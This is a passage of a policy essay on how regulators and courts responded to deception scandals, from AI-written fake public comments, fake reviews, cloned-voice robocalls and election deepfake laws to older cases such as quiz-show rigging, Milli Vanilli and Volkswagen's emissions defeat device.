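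It is also unclear how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. The district contacted roughly 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine. Only five replied, and three said they hadn't written the comments. Five replies are far too few to support an estimate, and the district never firmly concluded that AI had written the comments.

Insiders told the Times that the messages almost certainly influenced the board. This is plausible because the vote was 7–5, and one member changing sides would have produced a tie. But Klink said that almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge. The rules might therefore have failed even without the fake comments.

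Officials elsewhere have reported similar campaigns. Residents of the San Francisco Bay Area told the San Francisco Chronicle that they never sent the letters their local air district received in their names. Seemingly fake comments have opposed renewable energy projects in Ohio and other parts of the country, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

### California's ban on AI impersonation

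The Los Angeles case led to a law just over seven months after the exposure. In March 2026, state legislators asked California's attorney general to investigate, CleanTechnica (2026) reported. Senator Christopher Cabaldon cited the Times story in support of his bill, SB 1159, which passed its final votes in August by 74 to 0 and 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30.

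Most of SB 1159 states that AI systems are not "persons" with a right to comment, attend meetings or request public records. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) notes that no government agency treats AI as a person, so it isn't clear what this part will achieve. At the committee's suggestion, Cabaldon added a more substantial provision. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person submitted information to a government agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than an ordinary person would.

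Two obvious weaknesses of the ban are that its section sets no penalty and that it applies only to fakes made with AI. Suppose the furniture chain that runs Anna, the undisclosed phone bot, wants to stop a state agency from regulating such bots. The chain would break the law if it had AI write 5,000 different letters in the names of people who never agreed to them. But SB 1159 probably wouldn't apply if it pasted those names under a single letter, as the lead generators did in 2017, although that may still be fraud under older laws.

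### Devumi's fake followers

Devumi sold followers, likes and views to people who wanted to look popular on social media. Its customers included actors, athletes, academics and models, according to The Hill's *Company that sold fake social media followers settles with NY state*. The followers were bots, or accounts that one person ran while pretending to be many. From 2015 to 2017, Devumi and related companies took in about $15 million from roughly 250,000 sales (The Star, 2019). Some customers mistakenly thought they were paying for real endorsements.

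In January 2018 the New York Times revealed that Devumi had supplied more than 200 million fake Twitter followers. Twitter promptly blocked Devumi's accounts and removed them from its customers' follower counts, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The bad publicity and Twitter's action put Devumi out of business in the middle of that year, before any regulator had penalised it.

Devumi settled with New York in 2019 for $50,000, according to Mondaq. The attorney general's office called it the first finding by a law enforcement agency that selling fake engagement is illegal (Gizmodo's *New York Attorney General Finds That Sale of Social Media Bots*). The settlement relied on existing laws against deceptive business practices, false advertising and impersonation. The FTC settled that October for $2.5 million, but Devumi's owner, German Calas, had to pay only $250,000 of it, according to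 the law firm Paul, Weiss (2019). The two payments add up to 2% of Devumi's revenue.

The trade in fake followers may not have shrunk after Devumi closed, since customers could go to another seller. Six years after the exposure, the FTC still considered the practice common enough to ban by name in a rule mainly about fake reviews.

### The federal rule on fake reviews

Fake reviews were illegal in the United States before there was a specific rule against them, because the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) general power against deceptive business practices covered them. The agency had also published voluntary guides for advertisers, which it updated in 2023. In August 2024 it adopted the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on October 21. The rule mainly changed enforcement, by allowing the FTC to ask courts to fine businesses that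 knowingly break it.

The rule forbids businesses to:

- write, sell or buy fake reviews and testimonials
- pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative
- publish reviews by their own managers or staff without disclosing the connection
- present a review website they control as independent
- suppress bad reviews by threats, or pretend that the reviews they display are complete
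- sell or buy fake followers and views to exaggerate somebody's influence for commercial purposes

The rule bans false reviews, whether a person or software wrote them. A customer can use a chatbot to tidy up her complaint about a sofa, but a glowing review from a customer who doesn't exist is illegal. This is a better design than California's ban on fake comments because nobody has to prove that AI was involved.

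The maximum fine was $51,744 per violation when the FTC adopted the rule, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*. If the furniture chain knowingly bought 200 five-star reviews and a court counted each as a violation, it could owe up to

200 × $51,744 ≈ $10.3 million

New York's penalties for fake comments came to 59 cents each, but companies agreed to pay that amount, so comparing it with a maximum fine is a little unfair. Huge fines also have little effect if nobody collects them, as robocalling cases have shown. The FTC could collect much more easily from a furniture chain, which has shops and a bank account, than from a swindler abroad. Firms that sell fake reviews may be harder to reach.

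The final rule doesn't specifically forbid review hijacking, in which a seller moves one product's good reviews to a different product. The FTC can still act against hijacking under its general power, and it did so before the rule existed, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The FTC Cracks Down on Fake Reviews with New Rule*. Britain's 2024 consumer law also bans fake reviews, and it goes further than the American rule by requiring websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. Websites can often spot fakes more easily than officials can, because they can see who posted a review and whether that person bought anything.

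The American rule can't meet the five-year test for durability before October 2029. Even if it lasts, it is weak evidence for the self-correction argument. The National Apartment Association's *FTC's Final Review on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* describes it as a response to the growing number of deceptive reviews, not to a particular scandal. Officials who had worked on the problem for years wrote it, with advice from businesses, consumers and state attorneys general.

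### Why reviews got a federal rule and comments didn't

Fake reviews harm shoppers and also "divert business away from honest competitors", as FTC chair Lina Khan said in a statement quoted in NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024). A shop that loses customers this way has good reason to support a ban, and trade associations were among those who commented on the draft rule. Olson's theory predicts that such concentrated interests will get results, whereas people whose names appear on fake comments have no trade association.

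California's experience supports this explanation. The registered supporters of SB 1159 included nine cities, two counties and several associations of local governments. Local governments were an organised group with a stake in the bill, because they would otherwise have to sort through the fakes themselves. The bill became law, but it might have passed without their support, as no legislator voted against it in the final votes.

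The FTC also had an easier job because it already had authority over deceptive reviews and needed only to add fines. No federal agency has similar authority over comments, because each agency runs its own consultations. This helps explain why there is no government-wide rule, but not why agencies do so little about fakes in their own consultations. New York was also able to penalise the lead generators under existing state law.

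Agencies may do little about fake comments because the fakes often support what they already want to do. The broadband industry's fake comments supported the FCC's repeal, and the suspicious comments on retirement savings supported the Labor Department's own proposal. Rashid thought the Trump administration didn't seem very concerned about them. By contrast, the South Coast district's staff tried to verify the comments attacking rules they had spent nearly two years on. The Bay Area's air district, whose rules another campaign targeted, registered its support for SB 1159. These are only four cases, but they suggest that agencies have the most reason to investigate fake comments when the fakes oppose them.

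The lack of a measurable loss is a weaker explanation. The FTC acted against fake reviews even though shoppers rarely know what a fake review cost them, and California banned AI-written fakes without anyone having to prove a financial loss. Still, the lack of a measurable loss makes it hard to sue for damages over fake comments and may have kept the penalties low. Someone whose dead mother's name appears on a fake comment supporting a cryptocurrency rule may be furious, but she hasn't lost any money. Opponents of the rule can't easily show a loss either, because the agency can say that it never counted the comments.

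Rules against fake comments are also harder to write. Form letters are legitimate if the people named on them agreed to sign, so identical comments are not by themselves proof of fakery. California lets people comment at local meetings without giving their real names. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed SB 1159 partly because officials might have to invade commenters' privacy to find out who was human. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could call a real person an AI and ignore her. An online shop can limit reviews to people who bought the product, but a government that requires proof of identity may deter some of the people it is supposed to hear from. The South Coast district is nevertheless considering a system to verify that commenters are human.

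## Cloned voices in politics and entertainment

Synthetic voices, meaning speech generated by software, can imitate a particular person. Since 2023 such clones have angered voters, politicians, musicians and actors. The people whose voices were copied have generally won more protection than the people who were fooled.

### The fake Biden call

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It used his catchphrase "malarkey" and told them to save their vote for November, implying that they could not vote in both elections. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) identifies political consultant Steve Kramer as the man responsible. Kramer wrote the script, paid a street magician $150 to make the recording, and hired a company that placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

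Kramer also made the calls display a number belonging to the household of a former state party chair, who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name. The number made the message more convincing but exposed the deception almost at once. The first puzzled voter called back at about 6:17 p.m., and ten more calls had come in by about 8. The former chair alerted the state attorney general the next morning.

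Kramer later said he had been trying to provoke a backlash. He testified that he was worried about the lack of rules on AI in campaigns and thought of the call as "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His behaviour at the time suggests otherwise. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician says he was asked to delete their emails. Kramer took responsibility a month later, three days after the magician went public.

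### A ruling within three weeks

On February 8, 18 days after the calls, the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 robocall law. This was unusually fast for a regulator responding to a scandal. But the agency had already suggested this reading in a November 2023 notice (JD Supra), so the idea came before the scandal, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

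The FCC (2024) headed its announcement "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal", which overstated the change. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explained the next day that such calls are still legal under the same restrictions as other recorded messages. For example, a furniture chain can use a phone bot called Anna to ring customers who have agreed to automated calls. The call has to identify the company, but the ruling doesn't require it to disclose that Anna is software.

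The ruling may also not cover the cloned call that many people fear most, in which a relative seems to be in trouble and begs for money. The Congressional Research Service says such a call isn't legally a robocall unless the swindler uses an autodialer. That is debatable, because the 1991 Act also restricts calls that use an artificial voice, even if a person dials them, and since *McLaughlin v. McKesson* trial courts can decide the question for themselves. The answer may matter little in practice, because someone committing fraud is unlikely to obey robocall rules.

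### Who paid for the call

Lingo Telecom, the phone company that had vouched for the calls, settled in August 2024 for $1 million. The FCC had first sought $2 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). Lingo also agreed to check its customers and their numbers more carefully. It had earlier complained that the agency was applying new rules retroactively.

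The next month the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious:

3,000 × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000

The FCC fined Kramer for falsifying his caller ID, not for using a cloned voice. It treated the imitation as evidence that he meant to defraud voters, but the law against spoofing doesn't depend on what a caller says. If he had displayed his own number, the FCC could not have imposed this fine. The largest penalty in the most famous American voice-cloning case came from a law that Congress passed in 2010, when few people were thinking about cloned voices.

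When the FCC imposed the fine, its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, said, "We will find you, and you will pay," according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine Against Biden Robocaller* (2024). Kramer, who has said he won't pay, had 30 days before the agency could turn to the Justice Department.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges against him. Eleven were felony charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 were lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted organising the calls, but the defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in it, and that the message never gave his name. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire out of its usual early place in the calendar, and Biden wasn't on the ballot.

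Three voters did better in a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters, mainly because Kramer didn't appear in court. That November a federal judge entered a default judgment, ordered him to pay each voter $7,500, and banned him from making such calls again anywhere in the country. Kramer called the suit a publicity stunt and refused to pay the $22,500, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. Only Lingo agreed to pay a penalty, as part of its settlement.

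Kramer may have little reason to change his mind about paying the fine. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's fines partly because an FCC order doesn't compel anyone to pay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) explains that if someone refuses, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the whole case again, before a jury if the defendant wants one. No interest builds up in the meantime. The spoofing case against Kramer looks strong because he told investigators he chose the number deliberately. But the department has pursued few of the robocall fines the FCC has sent it.

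All this suggests that backlash is a weak deterrent. Kramer spent more than a year facing a possible prison sentence, which would frighten most consultants, but a foreign caller whom nobody could arrest wouldn't have faced that threat.

### Proposals that outlasted their supporters

In July 2024 the FCC also voted 3–2 to propose a rule that would have required broadcasters to ask political advertisers whether they had used AI, and to tell the audience if they had. ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads* noted that the agency had no authority over streaming services, where more and more of the advertising was going. That September the FCC published a second proposal, which would have defined AI-generated calls and required callers to disclose them.

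The advertising proposal never became a rule, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads*. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 review describes no disclosure requirement that the FCC has adopted for calls. It does describe the QUIET Act, a House bill that would require robocallers to disclose when an AI voice is imitating a human and would double some penalties for impersonation. The bill's disclosure provision suggests that the FCC has not already imposed such a requirement.

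The 2024 election seems to have ended the agency's interest. Brendan Carr, the senior Republican commissioner, had opposed the advertising rule (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*), and he then became chair under President Trump. In December 2025 he announced that the FCC would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

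For its February 2024 ruling, the FCC only had to reinterpret an old law, so it could finish while people were still angry. Adopting new rules required notice, public comment and a second vote. Less than a year after the fake call, a different party had won the White House.

### More than thirty state laws

State legislatures did much more. Minnesota had already banned some election deepfakes in 2023, and 11 states had rules on AI in political advertising by about 2024. By June 2026 more than 30 did, according to Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). WashU Law's table of these laws, *Political Media*, dates Oregon's, New York's and New Mexico's to between March and May 2024, and New Hampshire's to January 2025.

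The New Hampshire call probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. Two months is very little time to pass a law from scratch, and politicians were worried about realistic AI images and videos anyway. Still, this is the widest legislative response to any deception in this history, and it came without any deaths or stolen savings.

Wiley sorts the laws into three types:

- Disclaimer laws, the most common type, allow AI imitations in political advertisements if a clear label says what they are. New Mexico and Mississippi have laws like this.
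- Prohibitions forbid realistic imitations that are meant to deceive voters. Maryland and Texas have these.
- Likeness laws give people a right over their own face and voice, so that a candidate can sue over an imitation much as a company sues over a stolen trademark. Montana and Virginia have taken this approach.

An AI label may satisfy the law and still leave viewers deceived. In 2026 an attack ad on YouTube showed a convincing AI version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, reading what were apparently his own old tweets and adding invented approving remarks such as "so true". Broadcast Law Blog reports that the only sign the video was fake was a small "AI Generated" notice in one corner. The blog expected more such ads before the election.

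### What the courts objected to

California's laws began with a parody campaign ad that Christopher Kohls, who posts online as "Mr Reagan", published in July 2024. The ad used a clone of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice to make her seem to mock herself. Elon Musk shared it without mentioning that it was a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom said that such a video should be illegal. In September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

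Judge John Mendez struck down both laws within a year. AB 2655 required large platforms to deal with deceptive election content, in some cases by removing posts that users reported. In his August 2025 ruling against it, Mendez relied on Section 230, the federal rules that shield platforms from liability for what their users post, and gave no opinion on free speech, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Later that month he struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds. That law barred people from distributing deceptive media about candidates before an election, and Mendez wrote that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025).

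California appealed in September 2025. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers, the two sides filed their main briefs in early 2026. The plaintiffs argue that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, so the appeal could produce a broader ruling than the one California is trying to overturn.

A court struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes in January 2026. The law set criminal penalties for recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The wording, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), is very broad, because nearly all political speech, including satire, is meant to change how people vote. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, brought the case, and the legal scholar Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political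 Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satirists.

Wiley attributes the California and Hawaii defeats to missing exemptions for satire. That explanation is probably too simple, because a court struck down the platform law under Section 230. An exemption for satire also would not clearly answer the objection that a law singles out speech by its content and speaker.

Legislators also have to require disclaimers that viewers will notice, but a label that viewers can't miss may burden speech too much to be constitutional. When Mendez first blocked AB 2839, in October 2024, he observed that the label it required would have filled the whole screen in a video like Kohls's. The label on the Talarico ad, by contrast, was easy to overlook.

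Minnesota's law is still in force, but no court has ruled that it respects free speech. The law makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused a request from Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, to suspend the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the court refused because Franson had waited 16 months to ask.

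Musk's company X has also challenged the Minnesota law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides the law but left its First Amendment claim undecided. Minnesota may have fared better than California on Section 230 because its law punishes people who share deepfakes, whereas California's AB 2655 gave duties to platforms.

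The safest design is probably much narrower than any of these. In a 2018 case about what voters may wear to the polls, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. Kramer's call would fit that description, because it implied that people who voted in January would lose their vote in November. A law limited to such lies would not cover the Harris parody. It also would not cover a fake recording, in a candidate's cloned voice, of a confession to a crime the night before an election, which is closer to what legislators fear.

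### Drake, Scarlett Johansson and the right to a voice

In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of the voices of the singers Drake and the Weeknd. It was played millions of times before Universal Music, which releases both men's records, had it removed from the main streaming services. Universal's legal position was awkward because copyright protects recordings and compositions but not the sound of a voice.

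Ghostwriter had said that the song used AI, so many listeners weren't deceived. The record industry was angry that somebody had taken a valuable voice without permission, and labeling the song as AI would not have satisfied it. A year later Drake used an imitation of the dead rapper Tupac Shakur's voice in his own song, then withdrew the song when Shakur's estate threatened to sue.

The actor Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI was also mainly about permission, since people knew the voice was a machine's. In May 2024 the company demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky. Many people thought it sounded like Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. She said she had turned down a request from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to provide a voice. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress and had never intended a resemblance, but it withdrew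 Sky within days. That decision, like Google's promise that Duplex would identify itself, did not restrict any other company.

Two months earlier, in March 2024, Tennessee's governor had signed the ELVIS Act, which no legislator voted against. The act added voices, both real and simulated, to a state law that already protected people's names and likenesses. It can also hold companies liable if their tools exist mainly to make unauthorised imitations. Performers can sue, and so can record companies on behalf of the artists they have under contract.

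Olson's theory explains this result well. Music is a major industry in Nashville, its companies had a lot to lose, and hardly anyone in Tennessee was organised to defend voice cloning. The right to sue also gives wealthy companies a reason to enforce the act for as long as voices are worth money. The act took effect in July 2024, so it can't pass the five-year test until 2029. Its prospects look better than those of California's bot law, which nobody profits from enforcing.

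Congress has been slower to act for the same interests. The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the country a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and require platforms to remove unauthorised ones after a complaint. Senators from both parties introduced it in July 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended, and they reintroduced it in April 2025 with support from record companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and OpenAI. Critics, including EFF, fear that platforms would remove lawful parody to avoid being sued.

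New York's law on synthetic performers, signed in December 2025, looks more like a rule against deception itself, because it applies even when no real person's likeness has been copied. It requires advertisers to disclose an AI-generated performer who seems human but isn't recognisable as any real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. But actors had their own reason to want the law, since synthetic performers can take their jobs, and SAG-AFTRA campaigned for it. The law also exempts audio advertisements, so the furniture chain would have to disclose that Anna was synthetic if it gave her a face and put her in a television commercial, but not if she read the same script on the radio.

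### AI music and the fooled listener

Listeners to AI music have no comparable organisation. In the summer of 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown gained more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Journalists and listeners noticed that its members didn't seem to exist, and its profile eventually described it as a "synthetic music project". Many people were indignant, but the songs stayed on Spotify.

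Streaming services protect artists from imitation more firmly than they protect listeners from confusion. In September 2025, Spotify announced a policy of removing songs that clone an artist's voice without permission. It allows other AI-made music, and said it would show in a song's credits how AI had been used if the artist or label supplied that information. Disclosure therefore depends on the honesty of artists and labels, who have the most to gain from withholding it.

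Since June 2025, Deezer, a smaller French service, has used detection software to label albums that contain fully AI-generated songs, rather than relying on uploaders to disclose them. It also keeps such songs out of its automatic recommendations. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content and accepts requests to remove imitations of a singer's voice. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, went furthest in January 2026 by banning music made wholly or largely with AI.

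Listeners seem to want labels more than bans. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% couldn't tell AI-made songs from human ones, and 80% wanted AI music clearly labelled. Deezer promotes its own labelling of AI music, so it had an interest in that answer. But the result resembles that of the British experiment with imitated politicians, in which most people wanted disclosure and few were outraged. Listeners lose very little when they learn that no band played a song they have enjoyed for a month. People have come to accept AI-made music on most services.

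### The comparison with sexual images

Congress was much more willing to restrict fake nudes. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, after the Senate had approved it without opposition. Its 48-hour removal rule has applied to platforms since May 2026. Federal law now punishes the publication of fake nudes even if they deceive nobody, but Wiley's June 2026 survey found that it still had no specific rule on deepfakes in political advertising, which can deceive thousands of people.

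Feeling is just as intense in state politics. In May 2026 Minnesota banned tools that produce AI-generated nude images of real people, by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Musk's company xAI sued five days before the law was to take effect. A judge refused to suspend it, partly reasoning that a company that feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that the state can impose fines while the case continues. Both of Minnesota's deepfake laws have survived partly because their opponents were slow to act, so their survival is weak evidence that courts will ultimately uphold either one.

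The contrast suggests that sexual abuse moves Congress far more than deception does, but other differences between the laws could also explain it. The First Amendment protects political speech especially strongly, so a careful legislator might support the law on sexual images and hesitate over the one on political clones, however angry voters were. A clone of a politician may also be a legitimate joke, while a naked picture of a teenager has no legitimate use to protect.

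The election laws in more than 30 states also show that deception can lead to legislation without a sexual or financial injury. But this case is unusual because the legislators are potential victims themselves, and a cloned voice could make any of them lose the next election. Most of these states let the candidate whose voice was copied sue, while fewer give that right to the voters who believed it.

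## Older deceptions whose outcomes are known

Most laws on bots and cloned voices are too new to be judged by the five-year test for a durable rule. The outcomes of four older scandals are known: subliminal advertising in 1957, rigged quiz shows in 1959, the lip-syncing pop duo Milli Vanilli in 1990 and Volkswagen's diesel cars in 2015. Only the Volkswagen case is plainly machine deception, since the company used software to cheat on emissions tests. But in each case people came to believe that someone had secretly fooled them, and some demanded rules.

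### Subliminal advertising

On September 12, 1957, the market researcher James Vicary announced a new kind of advertising at a press conference in New York. He said he had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds during the film *Picnic*, according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*. Nobody could consciously see the words, but Vicary claimed popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%.

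According to the trade magazine B&T, Vicary expected people to be pleased because invisible messages could replace annoying advertisements. He told reporters that he didn't fear regulation and only wanted to know "the rules of the road" (Broadcasting Telecasting (1957)). The public was horrified, and Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, a best seller that year about advertisers' use of psychology, added to the alarm. Britain, Australia and America's National Association of Broadcasters all banned subliminal advertising "sight unseen", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*.

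Nobody had shown that the technique worked, and researchers who tried to repeat Vicary's results failed. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* dates the American broadcasters' ban to June 1958 and argues that the industry felt free to denounce the technique because it was apparently useless. In 1962 Vicary called it a "gimmick" and admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything, but his admission got much less attention than his original claim. Most accounts now hold that he never flashed anything onto a screen.

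The bans protected the public from a deception that probably never took place. This is a problem for the self-correction argument, which assumes that anger follows the discovery of real deceptions. Here a frightening story was enough to bring about the bans, and they remained after the story was corrected.

In the United States the restriction is fairly loose. The FCC apparently has no regulation that specifically forbids subliminal advertising, but it considers it "contrary to the public interest", according to a University of Michigan page. As late as 2019, the agency's rulebook entry on the subject only referred to a notice from 1974 (FCC's *Subliminal perception* (2019)). In September 2000 the FCC wrote to 217 television stations that might have shown a political advertisement in which the word "RATS" appeared for a split second. The man who made the advertisement said this was a coincidence.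 Time reported that the FCC also made an exception for one station, apparently KAKE-TV in Wichita, letting it use the technique to help with a police case.

European law extended the ban on subliminal techniques from advertising to AI. Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the main EU law on broadcasting, bans these techniques in commercial communications. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act included a ban on AI systems that use "subliminal techniques". The European Parliament got manipulative and deceptive techniques added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The resulting ban, Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, has applied since February 2, 2025. Two days later, the Commission published guidelines that link the ban to the aims of the broadcasting directive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited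 AI practices*.

Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although the Future of Privacy Forum calls enforcement highly fragmented. The ban covers only manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If the furniture chain's phone bot Anna sells somebody a decent sofa at a fair price, Article 5 probably doesn't apply, but the Act's separate disclosure rule for chatbots would.

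The bans on subliminal advertising have lasted for more than 60 years, and the obvious reason is that nobody lost much because of them. The 4A's, the trade association for American advertising agencies, writes in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* that there is no evidence that advertisers ever used the technique widely. The association has an interest in saying so, but the failed attempts to repeat Vicary's results support its claim. The bans would be harder to maintain if the technique became profitable, and Discover reports newer research suggesting that it could work.

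### Rigged quiz shows

The producers of the NBC quiz show *Twenty-One* ran its first episode honestly in September 1956. Contestants got so many questions wrong that co-producer Dan Enright called the episode "a dismal failure", and the sponsor was reportedly furious, according to *1950s quiz show scandals* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The producers then began giving favoured contestants the answers and telling others when to lose.

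Rigging a television quiz show was deceptive but not illegal, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. At House subcommittee hearings in 1959, Charles Van Doren, the most celebrated champion of one rigged show, admitted taking part in the fraud. The subcommittee recommended wider federal powers over television. Congress rejected that idea and in September 1960 passed a much smaller amendment to the Communications Act. The Visitor Center traces the amendment's language to Robert Kintner, the president of NBC, who had proposed making rigging a crime and said that his network had known nothing about it.

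The amendment forbids anyone who intends to deceive the audience from secretly helping a contestant, or from bribing, persuading or intimidating a contestant into holding back. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. It was still in force in August 2026, nearly 66 years after Congress passed it (U.S. Code's *Prohibited practices in contests of knowledge, skill, or chance*).

The networks accepted a ban on a practice that had already disgraced them, and they escaped closer supervision. This is an excellent example of Stigler's theory that industries shape regulation to head off something worse. The networks also kept the contests. By 1977 the Chicago radio station WLS was giving away 20 cars, 30 Hawaiian holidays and a house in a single game, according to *The Federal Regulation of Broadcast Station Contests*, a law journal article. Honest contests could evidently attract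 an audience, so broadcasters had little reason to want the ban repealed.

The ban on rigging quiz shows is also fairly easy to police. Any contestant who is given the answers becomes a witness, and one who agrees to lose may later regret it. The low cost of complying and the risk of exposure probably do more to keep quiz shows honest than the maximum fine, which Congress set in 1960 and which is small compared with a network's revenue.

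### Milli Vanilli

In July 1989 a recording began to skip during a Milli Vanilli concert in Connecticut, which revealed that Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan were miming. In November 1990 their producer, Frank Farian, told a press conference that they hadn't sung on their album either (Mental Floss' *8 Unforgettable Lip-Sync Incidents*). By then the duo had won a Grammy for best new artist, which the organisers withdrew.

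Fans and their lawyers filed at least 26 lawsuits. A federal judge in Philadelphia refused to let two of them proceed as class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many (Los Angeles Times, *Milli Vanilli Lawsuits Denied*, 1991). In Chicago, the record company Arista offered buyers $1 to $3 off their next purchase, which it said would cost it at least $25 million. The judge rejected the offer (New York Times, *Judge Rejects Milli Vanilli Refund Plan*, 1991). A lawyer in a related case had complained that Arista would profit from the people it had defrauded, since they would have to buy another record to use the discount (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

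The judge then approved real refunds of $1 for a single, $2 for an album or cassette, $3 for a compact disc and $2.50 for a concert ticket (*Small Victory for Milli Vanilli Fans*, 1991). The record companies also paid $100,000 to Yolo County in California, and agreed to pay up to $100,000 more to a state fund, to settle charges of false advertising and unfair competition (Los Angeles Times, *Pop/Rock*, 1991). None of this required a new law, because existing law covered a record that named the wrong singers.

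Several state legislators wanted new rules anyway. Two New Jersey assemblymen proposed requiring promoters to tell fans when a performer would be miming. Similar bills appeared in Washington State and Michigan on February 12, 1991. Washington's would have made it illegal to sell tickets to a concert with recorded vocals unless buyers were told first (Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1844* (1991)). The state's digest lists no further action on that bill, and the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 82* (1991) went to a committee. None of these bills seems to have become law.

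The bills were basically flawed because they dealt with miming on stage, while the worst part of the fraud was on the record. A label on concerts would still have left Arista free to sell the same album with the same false credits. Boessenecker (1992) concluded in *Legislating Canned Performances* that disclosure laws were unnecessary, given existing law and the way pop musicians worked, and would also be ineffective.

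Miming was already routine at big concerts. Promoters told Time that recorded music cut costs and let fans see something "close to what they see on MTV". Hostile critics conceded that the young teenagers who bought many of the tickets didn't seem to mind. Since then, backing tracks and pitch-correction software have become ordinary in pop music, mostly without notice to the audience.

People got used to the practice, much as Hartzog's account of habituation predicts, but the two men who had been caught never recovered their careers. As in the FTX case, having someone to blame may have reduced the demand for rules.

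### Volkswagen's defeat device

A defeat device is anything that makes a car's pollution controls work less well in normal driving than in an official test. Laboratories test cars on rollers, at speeds that follow a fixed, public timetable. The main American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The fixed timetable makes results comparable, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like.

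Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, examined the software in the engine's control unit and worked out how it recognised a test:

1. When the engine started, the software checked that the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure, were within certain limits. If they were, it put the car in test mode, with its pollution controls fully on.
2. It measured the time since the car had first exceeded a set speed, and the distance it had travelled.
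3. It compared these with up to seven stored profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. Each profile set a minimum and a maximum distance for every moment.
4. Once the car had strayed outside every profile, the software switched to settings for normal driving, which let out far more nitrogen oxides.

In symbols, the car stayed in test mode as long as there was at least one profile *i* for which

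minᵢ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ maxᵢ(t)

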